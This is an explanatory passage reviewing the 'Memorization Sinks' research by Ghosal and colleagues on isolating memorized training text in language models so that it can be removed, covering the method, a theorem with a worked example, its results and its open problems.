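Ghosal and colleagues first tested whether such texts can be removed after ordinary training. They trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They then removed neurons chosen by two of the localization methods that Chang and colleagues had tested. Removing the ordinary repeated stories harmed the model's performance on new stories more than removing the random tokens did. This suggests that the model stored natural text partly in neurons it also used for language in general. However, Eichin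 and colleagues used removal to stop recitation with little harm to the model's performance on other text.

They also proved, for a two-layer linear network and under restrictive assumptions, that gradient descent does not store a repeated example in a separate direction even if one is available. Training in such a network favors weights with a small sum of squares. Changing one weight from 0 to 4 adds 16 to this sum, while changing four weights from 0 to 1 adds 4. Spreading a memory over several directions that the network already uses therefore increases the sum less than storing it in a separate one.

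The most direct way to separate memories from general ability is to update only the memorization neurons on repeated texts and only the remaining, general neurons on all other texts. When Ghosal and colleagues tried this, the model did worse on new text even with all its neurons in place, because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons made it do even worse.

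The second problem arises because the memorization neurons are active for every text, including texts that cannot change them. If an output should be 5 and a memorization neuron always adds 2, the general neurons learn to supply the remaining 3. Removing the memorization neuron then leaves an output of 3 instead of 5. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. They proved that it can occur in a simplified network even when the memorized example has changed only the memorization neurons.

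### Memorization sinks

Their solution resembles example-tied dropout. In the fully connected blocks of the small model, 70% of the neurons were shared and 30% were "sinks". Each layer had 4,096 such neurons, so about 2,870 were shared and 1,230 were sinks. Each text has an identification number that determines which sinks are active for it. The number stays the same when the text is repeated, so a repeated text always uses the same sinks. In the main experiments with this model, 30% of the sinks in each layer, or about 370, were active for any one text. After training, all the sinks are removed.

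The shared neurons learn from every text, including the repeated ones, which avoids the first problem of the strict division. They also can't rely on any particular sink, because each sink is usually off.

Sinks retain a memorized text better than shared neurons do because fewer other texts change the sinks. An ordinary model partly forgets a repeated text while it trains on others, then learns it again at the next repetition. Ghosal and colleagues followed one story that appeared every 40 training steps and found that this cycle was weaker in the model with sinks. Because the sinks still stored much of the story when it reappeared, the loss on it was lower, and training pushed the shared neurons less toward memorizing it.

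A theorem for a simplified layer describes this effect. It considers how much each group of neurons adds to the score of the correct next token in a repeated text:

shared neurons: at most *γ*[*k*(1 − *c*min) − (*N* − *k*)*εc*min]

sinks: at least *γ*[*k*(1 − *c*max) − (*N* − *k*)*pεc*max]

Here *γ* is the learning rate, *N* is the number of training steps, *k* is the number of those steps spent on the repeated text, and *p* is the fraction of other texts for which the sinks are active. The quantity *ε* measures how similar the activations for other texts are to those for the repeated one. The model's probability for any token lies between *c*min and *c*max. The first term in each bound represents learning and the second represents forgetting, which is smaller for sinks because of the factor *p*.

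Suppose the model trains on the repeated text 100 times and on other texts 10,000 times, *ε* is 0.5, both probabilities are 0.01 and *p* is 0.3. The shared neurons then add at most 49*γ* to the score, and the sinks add at least 84*γ*. But the theorem guarantees that the sinks contribute more only if *p* is below roughly *c*min/*c*max. This ratio is tiny in real language models because their token probabilities differ enormously, so the guarantee hardly applies to them. The lower bound for the sinks also appears to contain a mistake, because the paper defines *ε* as the smallest similarity to any other text, while a lower bound requires the largest.

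### How much the sinks remove

In the small model, removing the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so some of the memory remained in the shared neurons. On new stories, the model did about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. The method worked less well when 70% of the sinks were active for each text, as we would expect if sinks need protection from other texts. Smaller models also lost more general performance.

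Ghosal and colleagues then trained a model with 360 million weights on one billion tokens and another with 1.7 billion weights on two billion tokens. Most of the data was general text, but it also included 5,000 short stories that appeared repeatedly. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on these stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, both models did about as well as, or better than, models that had seen each story only once.

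Ghosal and colleagues reported loss but not how often the models still reproduced the stories. A model can reproduce a passage whenever the correct next token is the most probable one at each step, even if its probability is well below 100%. Closing half the gap in loss may therefore leave some passages fully recoverable.

### Near-duplicates and other open problems

In the larger models, each text's identification number comes from a hash, a number calculated from the text's tokens. Exact copies have the same hash, but changing a single token normally produces a different one. Two versions of a news article would therefore use different sinks, except for any that overlap by chance. Only the shared neurons would be active for every version, so memorization of the common wording could build up there. The same could happen with a quotation that appears in thousands of different documents.

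Ghosal and colleagues did not test near-duplicates. In the closest experiment, they sometimes gave repeated stories the wrong identification number. The method still worked when this happened in up to 10% of cases, but was much less effective at 50%. On the project page for *Memorization Sinks* (2025), they suggest that future versions could group texts by source, topic or meaning. They also leave for later work how to remove one memorized text while keeping the others.

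As of late 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication or a larger training run. It is also unknown whether specially designed prompts could recover the repeated texts from the shared neurons, the way altered embeddings recovered images from pruned image generators.
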